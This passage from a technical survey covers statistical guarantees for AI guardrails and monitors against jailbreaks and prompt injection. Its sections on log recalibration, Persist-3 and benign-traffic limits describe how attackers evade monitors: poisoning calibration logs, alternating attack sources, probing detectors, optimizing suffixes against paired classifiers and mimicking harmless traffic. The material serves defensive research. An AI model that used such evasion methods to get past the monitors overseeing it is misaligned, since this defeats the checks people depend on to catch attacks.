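Collecting fresh calibration data for every patch avoids the reuse problem, but the chance that at least one certificate is wrong still grows with the number of certificates. If each of 100 independent certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, that chance is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one error budget among all the certificates a service issues over its lifetime. The developer chooses each new version before collecting its calibration data. Every attempt uses part of the budget, even a discarded one, because otherwise a developer could keep drawing calibration sets until one happened to look good.

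If the developer knows the number of certificates in advance, each can get an equal share of the total error probability δ. If not, the r-th certificate can get 6δ/(π²r²), because these shares add up to δ over an unlimited series. Suppose a company patches its system every week for a year and wants each certificate to show that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. A certificate with its own 5% error probability needs 299 fresh attacks without a success. Dividing the 5% equally among 52 certificates raises this to 692 attacks per week. If the company uses the formula for an unlimited series instead, the last week's test needs 1,134.

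The certificates assume that scores keep the same distribution within each period, from calibration until the next patch, but the distribution may change in any way between periods. A certificate therefore still holds if attackers switch methods at the moment it takes effect, provided its calibration data already reflected the switch. If they find a new technique three days later, the certificate no longer covers them.

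Dubey and Huo add an alarm for such changes. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that the system misses more often than its certificate allows. Suppose the certificate allows a miss rate of 17.5%, and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.65 after a miss and by 0.65 after a success. Four misses in a row raise the wealth to about 49, enough to trigger an alarm set at 40. The wealth carries over from one version to the next. The chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most 1/40 plus the error budget for the certificates. In replays of recorded model scores, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. But the alarm needs the true outcome of every case it bets on, so it can't count attacks that nobody notices.

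The shared budget and the count of histories correct for the defender's choices because the test attacks remain a fair sample of future attacks, however the defender chooses the patch. If an attacker changes the distribution, the sample is no longer fair, and a smaller δ doesn't fix that. A patch can test well enough to get the 5.5% bound and still let through every attack of one rare kind, as with the obscure encoding, so attackers who switch to that kind always succeed. Jawad and colleagues also exclude adaptive attackers and changes in the attack mix from their guarantee.

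### Recalibrating on attack logs

A defender can keep up with such changes by recalibrating on recent attacks from the system's logs, but this lets attackers write part of the calibration set.

Suppose a log holds 100 genuine attacks, and an attacker adds 900 blatant ones. The guardrail rates the blatant attacks as highly suspicious, so their nonconformity scores are close to zero. At α = 0.10, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is the lowest score of any genuine attack. The guardrail now misses the other 99 genuine attacks. The new certificate is correct for the mixture in the log, but the attacker can stop sending blatant attacks once the new threshold is in place.

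A defender who knows that at most k cases came from the attacker can correct for them by taking the rank that the genuine cases alone would require and adding k. Here the 100 genuine cases require the 91st smallest score and k is 900, so the defender uses the 991st smallest score of the full set. At least 91 of the scores up to that point must be genuine, so coverage of new genuine attacks is at least 90%, provided they are exchangeable with the genuine ones in the log. But the attacker could instead add harmless-looking messages and get them labelled as attacks. The 991st score would then be very high, and the guardrail would block almost everything.

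Zargarbashi and colleagues, who developed CAS, give a guarantee for an attacker who alters existing calibration cases. They assume the attacker has changed at most k cases, either by modifying inputs within a fixed budget or by changing labels. Their method searches all the clean calibration sets that could have produced the observed one and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them would give. Coverage on clean new cases is then at least 1−α. The defender can combine this with protection against altered test inputs.

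If k calibration scores can change arbitrarily, the most cautious threshold lies k ranks higher. With 99 calibration attacks and α = 0.10, five altered scores raise the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th, and ten make the guardrail block everything. Without this correction, five altered scores could lower average coverage from 90% to 85%. If the attacker can change each score only slightly, the threshold doesn't have to rise as far.

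The defender cannot learn k from either correction. An attacker with many accounts can make k large, so the defender has to limit how many logged cases can come from one source or verify where the cases came from.

Successful attacks that never reach the log also distort calibration. The defender can allow for them by treating each missing attack as having an infinite score. With 99 logged attacks and α = 0.10, this works for up to ten missing attacks. With more than ten, the guardrail has to block everything.

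## When attackers respond to each new defence

Even a complete log of recent attacks contains only attacks on the old guardrail. Once the developer deploys a new one, attackers drop the techniques that stopped working, so the next log differs. Recalibrating on that log changes the guardrail again, and the attacks change in response.

Performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes this loop with a function D(f), the distribution of the data that arrives once a developer deploys model f. For example, a bank's lending rule affects who gets credit and therefore who later defaults, and a guardrail affects which attacks people send. A model f* is a stable point if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(f*). Retraining then returns the same model and the loop stops. A stable point need not be safe, since attackers may have settled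 on a technique that often works and that the developer can't train the model to block with the current method.

A defender can prepare in advance for every response that seems plausible, or keep retraining and calibrate where the loop settles.

### Calibrating on a family of manipulations

In *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025), the defender specifies in advance a family of manipulations that change an input but not its true answer. The method calibrates on the highest score each true answer reaches under any of them, as in the earlier example of a defender who runs five known attacks on each case. If the clean cases are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1−α the prediction set for a new case contains the true answer under every manipulation in the family.

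The manipulations may exploit the score function, but they can't depend on the threshold because the method computes the threshold from them. To cover attackers who know the threshold, the defender can include among the manipulations the attacker's best response to each possible threshold.

The hard part is choosing the family. Csillag and colleagues suggest modelling attackers who weigh the benefit of fooling the system against the drawbacks of altering an input. Another option is to simulate attackers, for instance with a language model. A third is to use a random search that tries a few small changes at each step and keeps the best. The family then includes every stage of the search up to a set maximum, so it also covers attackers who give up early.

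They tested the method at α = 0.10 on nine datasets, with two kinds of manipulation and two versions of each predictive model. Ordinary conformal prediction covered between 6% and 78% of manipulated cases, and the new method covered between 87% and 92%. In one test, simulated spammers altered their emails to keep the answer "spam" out of the prediction set. Coverage was 15% with the ordinary method and 91% with the new one, but the new method's sets grew by an average of 1.06 answers, when only two answers are possible. Retraining the classifier on manipulated emails raised ordinary coverage only to 40%, but it let the new method reach 90% coverage with 0.38 extra answers.

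These tests used the same manipulations as the calibration. If the real attackers use a manipulation outside the family, coverage is still at least 1 − α − d, where d is the total variation distance between the output distributions of the attackers' manipulation and the closest one in the family, averaged over inputs. Suppose the defender calibrates with one rewording program and the attackers use another. If the distance between the two programs' output distributions for the same message is 0.3 on average, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 60%.

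If both programs are deterministic, a single different word puts their outputs at distance 1, and the guarantee disappears. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend random manipulations. For long texts this may not help much, because two random rewriters will rarely produce the same text.

In the experiments, coverage held fully when attackers searched for fewer steps than the calibration assumed. Attackers who searched for longer could break it, unless the calibration already included so many steps that further ones changed little. Adding a small amount of random noise to the expected manipulations hardly affected coverage, but adding a large amount broke it. The retrained models were more sensitive to this mismatch than the ordinary ones.

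### How strongly the data react

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, let the loop run and ask for coverage at the stable point. Their results depend on the sensitivity L, which limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g)

The distance d(f, g) between two models can be any suitable measure, such as the difference between two thresholds.

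In one example, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score, from 0 to 1, reaches a cut-off. Suppose getting a loan changes a person's probability of default by 20 percentage points, and at most 20% of applicants have scores in any range of width 0.1. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 then changes the decision for at most 20% of applicants, and the distribution by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The sensitivity is 0.04/0.1, or 0.4.

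People can also alter their own data. In another example, a classifier gives each input x the score θ·x, where θ is a list of weights, and people want a high score. Moving from x to x′ costs them c times the squared distance. Their best choice is

x′ = x + θ/(2c)

When the developer changes the weights, everyone's inputs move by 1/(2c) times as much, so L is high when manipulation is easy (a small c). Mahrous and Di Pietro equate L with the size of this response, but the total variation distance also depends on how spread out the inputs are. If the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, L is about 0.2/c, which gives 0.5 at c = 0.4 and about 1 at c = 0.2.

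Their transfer theorem covers a developer who has come close to the stable point without reaching it. Suppose the current model is within ε of f*. The developer deploys it, waits for the data to respond and calibrates on a fresh sample. At the stable point,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Lε

The fresh sample gives coverage of at least 1−α on the current data, and the total variation bound limits the coverage loss at the stable point to Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% target gives at least 88% coverage. In simulations with five values of L, the loss depended almost entirely on Lε when Lε was at most 0.3, and coverage stayed above the lower bound.

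As long as the developer keeps the current model, the data come from that model's own distribution, and calibrating on fresh data guarantees 1−α coverage on that distribution for any value of L. The guarantee requires people to react to the model but not to the threshold, which the developer sets afterwards. This is unrealistic for a guardrail, because the threshold determines which attacks get through.

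### Two environments that the data can't tell apart

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, for any sensitivity bound L of 1 or more, no procedure with a fixed number of samples n can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and a non-vacuous set in every environment that has a stable point and sensitivity at most L. Their abstract puts the threshold at L > 1, but the theorem and its proof include L = 1.

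The proof uses two environments. In both, there is only one possible input, the outcome is 0 or 1, and the model is a number θ, the predicted probability of a 1. Let h be a very small number. In the upward environment, the true probability is θ + h, capped at 1−h. In the downward environment, it is θ − h, but never less than h.

1. When θ changes, the true probability changes by at most the same amount, so L = 1 in both environments.
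2. In the upward environment, ones are always slightly more common than predicted, so each retraining raises θ until it reaches 1−h. In the downward environment, θ falls to h.
3. At the stable point, the outcome is almost always 1 in the upward environment and almost always 0 in the downward one. The only non-vacuous set with 90% coverage is {1} in the first and {0} in the second.
4. For any θ the developer tries, the two true probabilities differ by at most 2h. If h is small enough compared with 1/n, the data can't reliably show which environment it is, so a procedure that always gives a non-vacuous set will too often give the wrong one.

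With n = 1,000 and h = 0.0001, a developer who deploys θ = 0.5 expects 500.1 ones in the upward environment and 499.9 in the downward environment. Values of θ near 0 are more informative, but not enough to reliably tell the environments apart. At θ = 0.0002, the expected numbers are 0.3 and 0.1, so the developer will usually see no ones in either environment.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all environments this reactive, but a procedure can still succeed in a particular one. The proof chooses h after the developer has fixed n. If h is instead fixed at 0.01, deploying θ = 0.02 produces ones either 3% or 1% of the time, and 1,000 samples are enough to tell the two environments apart. L is an upper limit, so this pair with L = 1 is also a counterexample for every larger L. Measuring L = 5 therefore does not show that an environment is hard. Attackers who switch completely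 from family A to family B after a tiny change to a guardrail have a very large L, but a guardrail that misses at most 10% of each family has at least 90% coverage for any mix of the two.

The result also applies only to the stable point. If the developer stops retraining and leaves θ at 0, the outcome is 0 with probability 1−h in both environments, and the set {0} is valid and informative. Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on the stable point because they expect developers to keep retraining until the model stops changing. But a company that freezes its guardrail between patches needs coverage for the version it has deployed.

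The theorem and a 2025 result by Perdomo, which Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Perdomo shows that a model can always give probabilities that match observed frequencies, however strongly people react to them. In the two environments, for example, every θ is correct to within h, but the developer can't use an accurate forecast of 50% to exclude either outcome.

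Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran their own retraining algorithm on the two environments, with h = 0.5/n. It failed in every run with 100 samples, in about 74% of runs with 500 and 89% with 1,000, and in every run with 5,000 or more. With large samples, it nearly always failed by returning the vacuous set.

### The data cost when L is below 1

Below L = 1, an error in the data still grows as it passes through the loop. Suppose two environments differ by a small amount e for every model. The first retraining moves the model by e, the data then move by a further Le, the next retraining adds L²e, and so on. The total is

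e + Le + L²e + … = e/(1−L)

To estimate the stable point to a given precision, the developer therefore has to measure the data 1/(1−L) times as precisely. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about 1/(1−L)² times as much data.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with informative sets can avoid this penalty in the worst case. Their proof has a small gap, because some of its probabilities approach 0 or 1 as L approaches 1, and a given difference is easier to detect near those values. Keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1, as the paper does elsewhere, closes the gap.

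Two retraining methods achieve coverage close to the target. One averages the models from later rounds and needs only the minimum amount of data, up to logarithmic factors, but it assumes a smooth loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack. The other assumes less about the loss but needs up to 1/(1−L)³ times as much data.

| L | Minimum data, compared with no feedback | Data for the method with weaker requirements |
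|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

If a test needs 300 attacks when attackers don't react, the minimum rises to about 3,300 at L = 0.7 and 30,000 at L = 0.9.

In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of samples that brought the miss rate within two percentage points of the target was about 107/(1−L)² + 97. That is 204 samples at L = 0 and about 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is about 6-fold, rather than the 11-fold that 1/(1−L)² alone would give, because the constant 97 doesn't depend on L. Another experiment combined real credit data with simulated manipulation. As manipulation increased, coverage with the old calibration data fell well below 90%. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to the target but widened the intervals.

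### Staying within the limit along the way

Coverage at the stable point doesn't protect anyone while the developer is still retraining. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that keeps the error rate below α at every step. It also assumes people react to the threshold, which suits a guardrail better.

For a guardrail, the method would start with a threshold that blocks everything and lower it in steps. Each time, it picks the lowest new threshold for which

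miss rate on current attacks + sampling margin + τ · (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α

The miss rate is the share of attacks sent against the old threshold that the new one would have missed. The last term allows for the attackers' reaction to the change. Suppose α is 10%, the sampling margin is 3 percentage points and τ is 0.5. If lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would miss 1% of current attacks, the reaction term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9%, which is acceptable. Lowering it straight to 0.8 would not be acceptable, because the reaction term alone would be 10% and the sampling margin would take the sum above α. After each step the developer collects attacks against the new threshold, so the next reaction term only has to cover the next change.

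If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, then with high probability every threshold keeps the miss rate at or below α, and the last one is not much stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues tested this on credit applications, with simulated applicants who lowered their apparent risk when that would get them approved. The error rate stayed below its 30% limit when τ was large enough, and for some smaller values too. With 2,000 cases per step, the method guaranteed only a final rate within 8.2 percentage points of the limit, which would be too coarse for a guardrail with a 10% limit.

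Robotics researchers face the same loop, because pedestrians and other vehicles react when a robot changes how much room it leaves them. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) also add an allowance at each update. If the current plan uses a safety radius of 1.2 metres and the next plan could shift a pedestrian's path by up to 0.2 metres, the new radius is 1.4 metres. They object to methods that guarantee safety only once the updates converge, which may never happen.

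*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a method of that kind, recalibrating after each deployment. The method converges if the sensitivity of behaviour to the safety margin, multiplied by the sensitivity of the calibrated margin to behaviour, is below 1. In a simulation with three vehicles that all reacted to one another, a single calibration missed 40.4% of positions against a target of 10%. After four rounds of recalibration the method missed 11.0%, or 7.1% if it also retrained the predictor. In a longer run without retraining, the margins, which had appeared stable, began to change again.

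### What a developer would have to measure

None of these papers tests jailbreaks or prompt injection, so applying the theory to these attacks is an inference. The developer would first need to define a distance between guardrails, such as the share of a fixed set of messages on which their verdicts differ. The developer would then deploy two versions to comparable groups of attackers, give them time to adapt, and label the attacks each version receives, including the successful ones.

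Suppose the two versions disagree on 5% of the fixed messages, and attacks in an obscure encoding make up 5% of the traffic against one and 35% against the other. The total variation distance is then at least 0.30, so L is at least 0.30/0.05 = 6. Another pair of guardrails or another feature of the attacks could show a larger change, so this is only a lower bound, and no number of such trials can prove that L is small.

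An L of 6 also doesn't show that the guardrail is above the threshold of 1, because L depends on the units of distance. Doubling every distance between models halves L, even though the attackers behave the same way. In the impossibility proof, the scale has a clear meaning because the model is a predicted probability. For a guardrail, the developer would also have to measure how much retraining changes the model when the attacks change. If a 30-point rise in encoded attacks leads to a retrained guardrail with different verdicts on 3% of the fixed messages, that sensitivity is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, and its product with L is 0.6. If the product stays at that level, each round of changes is 0.6 times the size of the previous one and the loop settles.

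The sensitivity that Li and colleagues use is easier to measure because it concerns only losses. For a guardrail that either catches an attack or misses it, the developer would compare missed-attack rates instead of whole distributions of text. Both approaches need labels for attacks that got through, and attackers in the two groups must not share what they learn.

### Attackers who never settle

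A stable point may not exist. Suppose retraining on attack family A produces a guardrail that misses 5% of A and 55% of B, and retraining on B does the reverse. Attackers who always send the family that the current guardrail handles worse succeed 55% of the time. The developer retrains on those attacks, measures a 5% miss rate on fresh examples and deploys the new guardrail, and the attackers switch to the other family. Each certificate is correct for the attacks the developer has just seen, but stops holding once the attackers respond. Calibrating on both families at once, as Csillag and colleagues would, avoids the cycle but blocks more harmless messages.

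That remedy requires the defender to know both families. Attackers can also invent a new technique while the guardrail stays the same, and then the framework no longer applies. D(f) is supposed to depend only on the deployed model, but the same guardrail would face different attacks in March and in June. No value of L can describe this, because the distance between a model and itself is zero, so the definition allows no change in the data.

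## Detecting new attacks, and guarantees that rest on benign traffic

A defender can't calibrate on a technique that nobody has used yet, but they can check whether incoming attacks still resemble the ones in the calibration set. They can test this with the same ranking that sets a conformal threshold, without knowing which attacks succeeded.

### From one unusual attack to an alarm

Let s(x) measure how far an attack x lies from the known attacks. Its conformal p-value is

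p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration attacks score at least as high as a new attack, the new attack's p-value is 3/100. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so a p-value of 0.03 or less occurs at most 3% of the time. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the new attack comes from a different distribution than the calibration attacks. Prediction sets use the same calculation, since the set for a target miss rate α contains exactly the answers with p-values above α.

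One small p-value is weak evidence of a new technique, because 1,000 attacks of a familiar kind will include about 30 with p-values of 0.03 or less. A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence by betting, like the alarm that Dubey and Huo designed for patched systems, but it bets on p-values instead of misses. The gambler's wealth starts at one unit and is multiplied by, for example, 1.5 − p after each attack. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this factor averages 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, however long it runs. If a new technique produces a p-value of 0.03 every time, the wealth passes 20 after eight attacks.

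Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be independent of the earlier ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) ensures this by ranking each case against all earlier ones, including those that arrived after deployment, so new attacks become part of the comparison. Suppose there are 100 old attacks and every new attack scores higher than all of them. The first new attack gets a p-value of about 0.01. After 100 new attacks, the next p-value can be anything up to 0.5, and after 900 anything up to 0.9, so the new technique soon looks normal.

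Keeping the comparison sample fixed avoids this, but an unrepresentative sample then skews every later p-value, and the gambler can profit even when nothing has changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that deducts a fee from every bet to cover this sampling error. With 500 comparison cases and 95% confidence, steady betting is profitable only if the average p-value is more than about 0.06 from 0.5. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the sample fixed, but bets against a predicted distribution for the next rank, which gives an exact limit on false alarms without a fee.

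Attackers benefit from waiting here too, because the gambler loses money on bets during a quiet period and has to win it back. Liu's group split the starting wealth among gamblers who begin at different times, so the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. They prove that no method with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid this logarithmic growth. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

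A martingale detects change rather than harm. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. A martingale can also raise an alarm when attackers switch from one familiar technique to another, even if the guardrail handles both.

### Persist-3

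In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether any single known source explains the recent attacks, where a source is an attack method applied to a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, uses the model's internal representation of each prompt, taken before the model answers and reduced to 32 numbers.

1. For each known source, measure how far the prompt is from that source's typical prompts, and use the source's own calibration set to convert the distance into a p-value.
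2. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts.
3. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the best-matching source.
4. Raise the alarm if this smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

For prompts from a known source, the average for that source is about 1. The threshold in the main test was 2.556, and crossing it requires the geometric mean of the ten p-values to be below about 0.08 even for the best-matching source. The third step matters because attacks from one known source look unusual when compared with another, so an alarm that went off whenever any source failed to match would react to familiar attacks. The fourth step filters out chance crossings, which allows a lower threshold. In a test on short streams, requiring three crossings instead of one raised detection from 21% to 47%.

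The rival detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream. At each prompt it takes the largest p-value across the sources, increases it to allow for sampling error in the calibration set, and bets on the result. In effect, another gambler starts betting at every prompt, so the detector can react to a change at any time.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They hid one method from the detectors in each of 330 configurations. The main test used streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the hidden method at prompt 501.

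| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| New source detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms with one known source throughout | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms after a switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Weak evidence adds up over a long stream, which favours SR-DKW. When Qian and colleagues restricted SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. Persist-3 has the advantage that an old source no longer affects it at all after twelve new prompts.

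The zeros in the table are not a guarantee. The streams reuse many of the same prompts, so they are not 1,835 independent trials. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, lengthening the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3 and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. Qian and colleagues prove nothing about SR-DKW's false alarms. For Persist-3, they bound the probability of an alarm at one fixed moment. With 99 calibration prompts per source and the threshold above, that bound is roughly 7%, which is too weak to limit false alarms over 1,000 prompts.

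They also tested each detector alongside two existing defences, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, by replaying recorded attacks on Llama 2-7B. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. Adding a detector raised the share of originally successful attacks that were caught or escalated by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points over the defence alone. For MTK, the share rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with Persist-3 and to 49.7% with SR-DKW.

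Some gain was inevitable, because extra escalation can only add interceptions. The detectors escalated an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams, and only five to eight of every 100 extra escalations stopped an attack that would have succeeded. The replay also assumes that escalation always prevents the harm and that attackers don't react to it.

### Mixing, drifting and probing

The theorems for Persist-3 assume that the developer froze the detector before the stream began and that prompts between two switches are independent draws from one source. Attackers can easily violate the second assumption by alternating between sources. When the stream switched between a new and a known source every twelve prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the new-source segments. When it switched every three prompts, the share fell to 8%, because attacks from the known source pulled the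 average down. Persist-3 still raised an alarm during at least one new-source segment in 61% of those streams.

Attackers can also cause false alarms by mixing familiar attacks, and could use this to flood the reviewers. The detector requires all ten prompts to fit a single source, and a mixture doesn't fit any one source well. An alarm went off in 61% of streams that switched from one known source to another every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of those that switched every 40.

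Qian and colleagues did not test slow drift, but Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors that compare a safety classifier's recent scores with a fixed sample of scores on harmless prompts. A monitor that used the latest 100 scores took 94 prompts to detect reworded harmful requests phased in over 50 prompts, and 210 when they were phased in over 200. In a simulation where the harmful requests made up a constant share of the traffic, this monitor detected them reliably only when that share was at least 20%. A detector that accumulated small deviations could do so at 4%, but it took about 930 prompts, including about 37 harmful requests.

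An attacker who can probe the detector can do better by searching for new attacks that resemble known ones. Across the eleven hidden methods, the detection rate correlated with the distance to the nearest known source at 0.98. Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new source produces p-values with the same distribution as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. Their theorems and tests both exclude an attacker who watches the detector's state.

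The problem is worse for a monitor that reads the scores of the classifier under attack, because an attack that fools the classifier also gives the monitor a safe score. Leong repeatedly streamed different samples of 22 attacks with suffixes optimized to get past one classifier. A monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs, while a monitor on a different classifier, Llama Guard, raised the alarm in 14. In a larger test, comparing the two classifiers' scores exposed 37 of 49 attacks that the first one rated as safe. But when an attacker with access to two related classifiers optimized against both at once, both ended up rating 11 of 20 prompts as safe, including some that one of them had rated as safe from the start. The attack succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both had initially flagged.

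### Why false alarms are easier to limit

A guarantee on missed attacks or false alarms requires a sample that resembles the future messages it covers. The attacker decides what future attacks will be, but false alarms involve only harmless messages, which come from ordinary users.

Suppose a developer calibrates on 999 harmless messages, using the guardrail's suspicion rating as the score, and blocks any message with a p-value of 0.01 or less. A new harmless message then has at most a 1% chance of being blocked. This holds even if attackers have read the calibration set, know the threshold and have changed their methods, because the proof doesn't involve attacks. Harmless messages are also plentiful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which looks for attempts to copy a model through repeated queries, sets its threshold using only batches of harmless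 queries.

Persist-3's false alarms lack this protection. They are known attacks misclassified as new ones, so the attacker controls the traffic that causes them.

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed attacks. A filter that blocked 1% of messages at random would satisfy the 1% limit. The GPT-4o email filter that Bista and colleagues tested also met the limit but missed almost half of the phishing and spam.

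### Testing classifiers on harmless paraphrases

Commercial and open jailbreak classifiers usually come with default thresholds and no such guarantee. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, tested five of them: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. Punjabi took 150 harmless prompts from two collections of requests that sound dangerous, and tested the classifiers on harmless paraphrases of each. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

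The test assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. If they are, the prompt's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of its paraphrases, whichever classifier is used. With nine paraphrases, for example, a prompt that scores above all of them has a p-value of 0.10. Punjabi's repair, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, uses this property to give each prompt its own threshold. The limit on false alarms is exact if the assumption holds.

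The repair reduced false alarms to between 11% and 23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Llama Guard 4 still caught 42%, while the other four classifiers caught only 10% to 14%, roughly the rate at which the repaired classifiers still rejected harmless prompts. Detection probably fell because the repair compares each prompt with its own paraphrases. Paraphrases of a harmful request are harmful too, and if a classifier gives them all equally high scores, the original doesn't stand out.

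The exchangeability assumption is also doubtful for these data. Punjabi found p-values far from uniform for all five classifiers. Exchangeable prompts would produce uniform p-values with any classifier, apart from ties, so the originals and the paraphrases probably differ in a way that affects the scores. For instance, a paraphrasing program might write more formally than people do. A developer can avoid this problem by calibrating on real harmless messages from the service's own users.

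### When benign traffic changes or attackers imitate it

Harmless traffic can shift without an attacker, for instance when a product launches in a new country. Leong calibrated a monitor on one collection of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that also included ordinary chat, code, fiction and longer conversations. The share of harmless streams that set off an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%.

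Like marginal coverage, the limit on false alarms is only an average, so some kinds of benign traffic can be flagged much more often than others. In Leong's data, for example, the classifier rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong removed these before measuring the monitor's false alarms.

If the developer recalibrates on recent traffic, attackers can influence the sample, as they can influence a log of attacks. If they add 9,000 bland messages to 1,000 genuine ones, a 1% limit on false alarms across the whole log allows a rate of about 10% for real users.

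Undetected attacks in the log have the opposite effect. If 20 of 1,000 logged messages are attacks and they have the highest suspicion ratings, the new threshold falls in the middle of those 20 ratings. The guardrail then misses about half of the attacks of that kind. It blocks almost no harmless messages, so the guarantee for ordinary users still holds.

Attackers can also make their messages resemble harmless ones. The total variation distance limits how many of them any filter can catch:

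share of attacks caught ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(harmless messages, attacks)

If the distance is 0.05 and the false-alarm limit is 1%, the filter catches at most 6% of the attacks. A monitor that examines many messages together can add up smaller differences, but *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) points out that harmless traffic heavily dilutes the attacks in a batch. If 1% of the messages are attacks, the distance per message between the mixed traffic and purely harmless traffic is at most 0.01, even when the attacks look nothing like ordinary requests.
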